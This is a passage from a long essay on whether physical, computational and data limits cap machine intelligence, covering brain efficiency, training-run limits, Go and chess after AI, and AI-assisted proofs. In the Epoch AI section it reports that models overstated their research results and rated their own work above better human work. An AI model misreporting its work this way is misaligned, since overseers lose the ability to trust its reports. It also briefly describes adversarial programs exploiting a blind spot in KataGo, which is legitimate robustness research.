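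At room temperature the bound allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi compare it with two language models, one with 410 million *parameters* (adjustable numbers) and one with a billion. Training the larger model took about 4.4 billion more joules and let it compress a billion tokens of text by an extra 450 million bits, or about 0.1 bits per joule. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Thermodynamics accounts for very little of today's inefficiency, which comes mainly from poor use of hardware, data movement, cooling and the learning method itself.

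### Is the brain already close to the best possible computer?

Jacob Cannell argues in his online essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit on energy efficiency for a computer of its size. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will already have made most of the improvement that physics allows.

He assumes that a reliable bit needs 5 to 50 times Landauer's minimum energy, because a bit stored with energy close to the minimum flips at random almost half the time. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy to pass a bit along. Brains and chips are both mostly wiring, and he calculates that the brain's wiring needs up to about 1 watt. He estimates that synapses need up to another watt, modelling each as a device that multiplies two signals using about 100,000 charged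 particles each time.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil objected to each step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Storing a bit more reliably takes more energy, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The thermodynamic minimum for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's 6,000 for the analogue method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy.

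Another critic offered ordinary coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-metre cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second while losing 0.9 watts as heat, or roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had put the theoretical minimum at about 10. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that the organiser of a contest to check the essay was at first sympathetic to Cannell, but became much more sceptical and concluded that the model of the wire was probably invalid.

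Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and that nobody yet knows how to build a practical computer that doesn't. That narrower claim may be roughly right, but it concerns efficiency, and an inefficient machine can still be very capable. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $17,500 a year, which is less than many people's salaries.

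### Distance and delay

A signal travelling through 15 centimetres of nerve at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds. In that time, light in an optical fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres, a little more than the distance from Los Angeles to Chicago. By this measure, a computer could span a continent and still send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

But the continental computer's signal delays are long relative to its clock cycle. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times per second, so it could fire about 15 times during a 15-millisecond delay. A chip running at a billion cycles per second completes 15 million cycles in that time. Cannell points out that the fastest signals travel about 10 centimetres per tick in both brains and computers. To benefit from a faster clock, a machine has to be compact or divide its work into parts that rarely need to communicate.

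Compact machines get hot. Cannell calculates that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its width would reach about 1,180 kelvins if it gave off the same power through its surface without active cooling. Engineers therefore keep chips thin and flat and attach large cooling systems, which push the chips further apart. A larger brain would have a related problem, although machines aren't confined by a skull.

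### How large a training run can be

Delay limits how fast a language model can be trained. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and its parameters are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of chips compute these adjustments at the same time on different examples, then combine them before starting the next batch. Each of the model's layers also has to wait for the output of the layer before it. More chips allow larger batches but don't remove these waits, and beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns.

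*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many arithmetic operations each constraint would allow in a training run by the end of the decade. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ | Data centres need electricity faster than utilities can supply it |
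| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | Factories can package only so many advanced chips |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | The supply of text, images and video is finite |
| Delay | 3 × 10³¹ | Steps in training have to wait for one another |

These are central estimates with wide margins, and the one for data ranges from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³². Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, also in 2024, were less optimistic about communication. They calculated that moving data between chips would start to waste a lot of hardware in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ operations, and that runs above about 10³¹ would be infeasible.

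Text may run out sooner than the table suggests. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that stock would support a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers can exceed this limit by reusing text, adding video, or training models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

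Actual training runs are far below all of these limits. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, Sam McCandlish of the AI company Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. Better methods have evidently produced much of the progress that people had credited to larger computers. The estimated limit on power would allow a run about two thousand times larger.

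Machines still use far more energy to learn than brains do. At the efficiency that Takahashi and Hayashi assume, 10²⁶ operations use about 110 gigawatt-hours, as much as a 20-watt brain would use in roughly 8,000 lifetimes of eighty years. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, similarly conclude that brains learn with orders of magnitude less energy. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's disadvantage, because a company trains a model once and can then run many copies.

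### How much a model can keep in view

A model's *context length* is the amount of text it can process at once, including the user's request and its own answer so far. By 2025 several commercial models accepted a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. That is far more than the few chunks a person holds in working memory, but someone who listened without interruption for a lifetime could hear 4.2 billion words, about 5,600 times as many as those models accepted.

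Standard language models compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A model that processed all 5,600 windows as one text would make about 31 million times as many comparisons as it makes for one window. Engineers can reduce this number by letting the model skip most comparisons, but it may then miss some that matter.

Memory use also grows, though only in proportion to the length of the text. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, stores about 330 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token. A million tokens would therefore take about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters.

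A model may also fail to use information in its input. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a relevant fact in a long text and asked about it in different words, so that a model could not find it by matching vocabulary. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 per cent on short texts to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its maximum length at the time. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the test illustrates that models, like people, can have access to information without noticing that it is relevant.

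### A proof that machines cannot learn to think like people

Better hardware can ease most of these limits, but it could not overcome a mathematically proven impossibility. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building a human-like mind by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the resources required grow so quickly that no realistic computer could supply them.

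In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method she likes. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses a human-like response slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible responses would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and her program needs to do only a little better. She may even fail to find such a program on most attempts, as long as she does not fail on almost all of them.

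The proof connects her task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022:

1. Someone supplies a source of examples, each with a yes-or-no answer. They promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.
2. Hirahara proved that finding out which is true is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.
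3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Give it the examples, and test the program it produces on new ones.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly does not.
5. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, Olivia Guest concludes that there "will never be enough computing power" to reach human-level AI through machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues expect any apparent success to fail rigorous testing.

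Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 3. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof lets her examples come from any source a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources are hopeless to learn from, such as the output of strong encryption. Human behaviour is much more regular. For instance, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess.

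Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs and their labels" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then rule out learning to recognise photographs, which computers have done well since 2012, and even learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Practical learning methods succeed because their designers build in assumptions that suit the data, and a proof about all possible data cannot include those assumptions.

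This objection seems to refute the claim that the proof settles the matter. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he leaves open that someone could repair the proof by describing human behaviour mathematically. Even a repaired proof would not put a ceiling on what machines can do, because it would concern machines that behave like people. A chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves a human would.

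### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some other supposed limits on computers rested on a false assumption. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether a row of switches can be set so that every rule in a list is satisfied. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Ten switches can be set in about a thousand ways, and 300 can be set in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

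In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that no method can escape this kind of growth. A better method might increase the number of switches it takes to double the running time, but adding that many switches would still double it. Faster hardware therefore helps little. If each switch doubles the time, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time.

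OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allows. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the proof completely unreadable, so he and other experts helped produce a clearer one before publication.

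The refutation makes almost no practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or rules. No computer could store such a problem. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the result also leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument requires that P and NP differ, but it does not require the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

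If the answer is no, the limit applies to brains as well, since a person following rules cannot solve a problem faster than a computer following the same rules. Brains are also limited by Turing's proof that no general procedure can answer certain questions. Such limits may stop machines from becoming all-knowing, but they are no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

### Prediction and the entropy floor

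For language models there is a formula for how performance improves with size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are estimated constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and L approaches E. E is the *entropy floor*, the unpredictability left in the data, below which no predictor's average error can fall. For example, even a perfect model of English could not reliably predict which name a stranger will sign at the end of a letter.

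Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Making both the model and its data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss only to about 1.81. Takahashi and Hayashi use a similar formula to show that each extra joule used in training yields less improvement than the one before.

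The floor, E, is uncertain. An estimate of 1.69 equals about 0.6 bits per character, which matches the lower end of Shannon's range for English. But other researchers refitted the same results in 2024 and got about 1.82. The floor also depends on the text, because computer code is more predictable than conversation.

A model near the floor may still have much to learn. Suppose a document gives a very long number followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but anyone predicting them has to find them from the long number, which is much harder. The primes look random to a weak predictor, though one with unlimited computing power could work them out. Takahashi and Hayashi account for this by measuring structure and randomness relative to the observer's computing resources. The example also shows that predicting a text can take more ability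 than writing it, so a model trained on human writing could exceed its writers, contrary to a common suggestion.

### A ceiling by agreement

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to limit AI deliberately. He expressed the loss as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's case for a metric that can "inform shared safety standards". Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

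The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some figures OpenAI published on how well models predicted private computer code that they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. A modest improvement in prediction accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

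Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Loss is measured before *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure, and that capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The companies' figures are also not comparable, because each company tests on its own code.

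Kaplan's objections seem right for a cap on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements alongside it, and companies could include tests of the finished model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's leaders would have little reason to propose this if they expected physics or a shortage of data to impose such a limit soon.

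### Copies that pool what they learn

Unlike people, digital machines can pass what they have learned directly to one another. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical copies of a model can each study different data, then average the changes to their *weights*, the parameters that store their knowledge.

Suppose three copies of a neural network start with a certain weight at 0.50, and training on separate data changes it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average change is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three copies and training continues. Each copy has now learned from data that only the others processed. Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

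A model with a trillion 16-bit weights would send 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to share them all. A person communicating at 10 bits per second would need about 50,000 years to send that much. Most of those bits are not new knowledge, so the model's real advantage is smaller, though still very large. Two people could not average their synapses even with a perfect connection between their brains, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in the other.

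Hinton calls brain-like computation *mortal* because the knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Digital computation needs more energy and precisely made chips, but any suitable computer can run the same model. Copies of a model can share what they learn through averaging only if they stay nearly identical, so they have to communicate often and tend to make the same errors. A chatbot's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so its copies do not automatically learn from one another's conversations.

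### Whether another limit is close behind

Removing one limit on machine intelligence may only expose another. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) accepts that machines will probably surpass people but doubts that their intelligence will then grow explosively. He argues, among other things, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to arguments based on speed alone, but today's models also differ from earlier ones in their training and design.

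Walsh also argues that returns from self-improvement may diminish. If a machine's first redesign improves it by half and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its ability rises from 100 to 150, then 175, then 187.5, but never passes 200. Nobody knows whether real improvements shrink that fast. Walsh observed in 2016 that learning algorithms had not improved themselves, but that is weaker evidence now that an AI has found a new algorithm for 3-SAT.

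He is more persuasive on where a ceiling might be. He writes that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to a general limit, or that any such limit is far beyond it. The physical limits described above leave a great deal of room, but they concern energy and speed, and nobody has shown how much either adds to understanding.

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation as well as a brain, so if only the brain improves, one of the others soon becomes the bottleneck. As evidence he cites science, which he thinks has progressed at a fairly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

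Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, of which scientists spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in eight seconds, but the cells would still take ten days to grow, so the project would go only ten times faster. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to expect much larger gains in mathematics, which involves little waiting, than in medicine. It is a weaker reason to expect small gains overall, because research that went ten times faster would still change medicine a great deal.

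## Direct comparisons of people and AI systems

Games are the easiest place to compare people with machines. A game of Go, for example, involves even less waiting than a mathematical proof, and it ends in a score that both players accept. There are also good records of what happened to human skill at Go after machines overtook people.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, compared professionals' play before and after that match. They graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program stronger than any person. For each position, they compared the program's estimate of the professional's chance of winning after the move played with its estimate after the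 move it rated best. If the two estimates were 52 and 55 per cent, the professional's move was three percentage points worse than the program's.

According to Kowatek's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, the quality of human Go play stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also found that professionals started to play more previously unrecorded moves, and that these moves became associated with better play.

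Professional Go players improved once they had a stronger player to learn from, although in 2015 the record of professional play would have looked like good evidence of a ceiling. Hundreds of professionals had studied the game since childhood, their incomes depended on it, and the standard had hardly changed in two generations. But nobody had identified anything in the human brain that prevented better play.

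Some of the improvement may be shallow, because professionals can memorise the openings a program plays most often, and a similar program used to grade their moves will rate those openings highly. However, a memorised opening covers only a small part of a game that often lasts more than 200 moves. The timing of the improvement is consistent with AI having prompted it, but there was no comparison group of professionals who never saw AlphaGo's games, so Shin and colleagues say only that AI may have prompted it.

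Go programs also had room to improve. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that played far better than any professional. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mostly by surrounding a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to defend, but amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

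### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why AlphaGo's moves were good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them directly to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, so it might have picked up ideas that no person had thought of.

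AlphaZero converts each position into a long list of numbers before choosing a move. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They wanted a list of weights, v, for which

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

held across many pairs of positions. Here z is AlphaZero's list of numbers for a position, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Each v that worked was a candidate concept. They then discarded candidates that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and candidates that were already well represented in human games.

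*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* describes a study of four chess grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024; Hou Yifan; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better when they tried new positions.

The researchers found that people could learn some of the things a machine knew and the best human players did not. However, the sample of four people was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn, so they could not determine how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether any ideas are beyond human understanding.

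### Perfect play

Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a supercomputer can do no better against either of them. Chess and Go have perfect play as well. In principle, someone could start from every possible final position and work backwards, labelling each earlier position a win, a loss or a draw, until they reached the start of the game. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nobody will ever do this for the full game, but perfect play is still a ceiling for people and machines alike:

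best human play so far ≤ human ceiling ≤ perfect play

best machine play so far ≤ machine ceiling ≤ perfect play

When a machine beats every living player, we learn that the best machine play so far is better than the best human play so far, but not where either ceiling is or even which is higher. In chess, it is hard to believe that people could ever catch up, but we base that judgment on how many positions a computer can examine, since the match results alone would not establish it.

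In draughts (checkers in the US), the machine's ceiling is known exactly. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007, after 18 years of work, that perfect play leads to a draw. Their program, Chinook, can therefore never lose, and no larger computer could do better against a perfect opponent. Marion Tinsley seems to have come close to the same ceiling. He lost fewer than ten serious games in about forty years, and he drew all six games of a 1994 match with Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw.

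Chess has been solved only for positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. In one of these, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would play a shorter ending of this kind, found earlier, no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. Neither the chess solution nor the table of shortest solutions to the Rubik's cube contains an explanation of why the moves work.

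In the full game, the best chess programs now draw with one another so often that tournament organisers make them start from openings that favour one side. The frequent draws suggest that the programs play almost perfectly, but they might also share a weakness that none of them can exploit. KataGo and rival Go programs shared such a weakness, which went unexploited until researchers searched for it.

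### The proofs of November and December 2026

Mathematicians have compared recent events in their field to chess, although mathematics has no perfect play because there is always another theorem to prove. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the same problem, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

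The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reject the comparison. They distinguish proofs that a machine can check from proofs that people can understand, and say that mathematicians want both. In their view, an AI that has given an answer has not solved the problem until someone supplies a proof that people can understand.

The Riemann hypothesis soon provided a more extreme example. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 primes up to 100 and about 37.6 billion up to a trillion. A formula estimates these counts, and the hypothesis limits its error. For primes up to a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million.

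In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the interesting zeros of a particular function (the inputs where it equals zero) all lie on one line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this Riemann hypothesis for at least 41.6 per cent of those zeros. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the whole hypothesis, but had raised the proven share to 67.2 per cent. The company did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof.

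On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had run it through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument.

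Nobody yet understands the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected that digesting the proof would take some time and noted that it appears to draw on some of the most advanced theory in the subject. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages if written out for people to read. Reading it at ten minutes a page would take nearly five years of forty-hour weeks. Checking the code at one line a minute would take about 136 years. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so a much shorter version may exist.

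De Toffoli and Duede's distinction describes this situation well, but refusing to call the problem "solved" seems too strict. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption, whether or not they understand the proof.

It is also unclear how much of this achievement was the machine's. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's own account that he steered the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. Chess went through a similar stage. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won a tournament open to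 any combination of people and machines, but as programs improved, their human partners contributed less and less.

Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a result to which the machine contributed more. It concerns transformations that move every point of a space according to a fixed rule. For example, a transformation of a flat sheet might double all horizontal distances and triple all vertical ones. Points on the horizontal axis stay on it, which makes the axis an *invariant subspace*. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, if a space has finitely many dimensions and its coordinates are complex numbers, such a transformation always leaves at least one line in place. For decades mathematicians had asked whether something similar holds in the most commonly used kind of infinite-dimensional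 space.

An internal Claude model constructed a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a transformation that leaves no closed subspace in place except zero and the whole space. The title of Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it.

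A specialist can read this five-page proof in an afternoon, so it was within human understanding even though people had failed to find it. Finding a proof can be far harder than following one, and the two abilities may have quite different ceilings. The long failure also doesn't prove that people would never have found it. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, although he says it is far from ready.

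Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely the ones they don't, so a list of successes could mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a good reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's point is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

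### Research tasks that nobody can check automatically

Yudkowsky also thinks the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. In reinforcement learning, companies can reward correct answers millions of times if a computer can check them. A proof checker is ideal for this, but no program can reliably judge whether a research report describes the most interesting thing in the data.

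In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

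For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its employees' jobs, and staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

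Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The standard was high, since most adults would also fail at an Epoch researcher's job, and graders may favour work that resembles their colleagues'. But a 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks fail to measure something important about research.

An earlier Epoch test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), bears more directly on Yudkowsky's prediction. Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already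 knew of it.

The models did badly on this task even though anyone can check an answer by running the training method and measuring the result. This may be because each test takes a lot of computing time, so a model gets far fewer attempts than it would at a proof, where a step can be checked in a fraction of a second. If that is the explanation, the important distinction is how much computing a test requires, and for now tests in AI research require a lot.

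Kapoor and colleagues' claim that the chasm is *growing* is harder to assess. A single round of tests shows the gap at one moment, and models could be improving at both kinds of task, but faster at one. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Doing a project's engineering would have been impressive a few years earlier.

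### How many examples each one needs

Machines do poorly when tests are expensive, partly because they need so many examples. A child has heard at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama 3 also learned programming, law and dozens of languages, which the child did not learn. The BabyLM challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting the training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. One of its tests presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

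The organisers reported that the first year's winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. A machine evidently doesn't need trillions of words of text to learn English grammar. But models trained on so little text have scored only slightly better than guessing on tests of basic facts about objects and people.

Some of the winning models also had an advantage over children, because they went through the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences only once. In the second year, the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, so in 2025 they allowed at most ten passes through the text.

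Sight seems unlikely to explain how children learn grammar from so little language, even though Yann LeCun estimates that an enormous amount of data reaches their eyes. If sight explained it, adding pictures to the training data should have helped language models, but in 2024 none of the BabyLM entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own simple models. Blind children also learn to talk at close to the usual age. Children may inherit a good starting point from evolution, have a better way of learning, or both.

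Machines also need far more practice at games than people do, though they can complete it much faster. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

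Needing 45 times as many games is a minor handicap for a machine that can easily generate them, but a similar need for examples would be a serious one in a field where each example takes a month of laboratory work or where history has supplied only a few. Someone deciding how to respond to a new kind of financial crisis, for instance, cannot practise on 4.9 million similar ones. In such fields, people's ability to learn from a few examples, which Griffiths traces to their short lives, is still a considerable advantage.

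### How wide is the human range?

People disagree about how quickly a machine with ordinary human ability would pass the best human. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that we usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that if the line also included mice, chimpanzees and possible minds far beyond ours, the two would be at almost the same point. On this view, an AI could seem stupid for decades, then pass Einstein shortly after reaching the village idiot's level.

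Another essay from the same year, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, gives a biological reason. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles those genes in every generation. If an organ needed ten particular genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution can therefore build complicated organs only from genes that nearly everyone has, so all healthy people share the same basic brain design.

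Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, replies that brains with the same design can perform very differently. Much of the genetic variation between people may consist of slightly harmful mutations. Cars of the same model can run perfectly, badly or not at all, depending on which parts are broken. Her reply seems right, though limited. Yudkowsky's argument shows that people's brains have the same parts, but it is little evidence of how much better one person can think than another.

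Grace also looked at past AI progress. AI Impacts found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the world champion, and that Go programs took more than 30. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander found these figures hard to reconcile with a narrow human range and considered several explanations.

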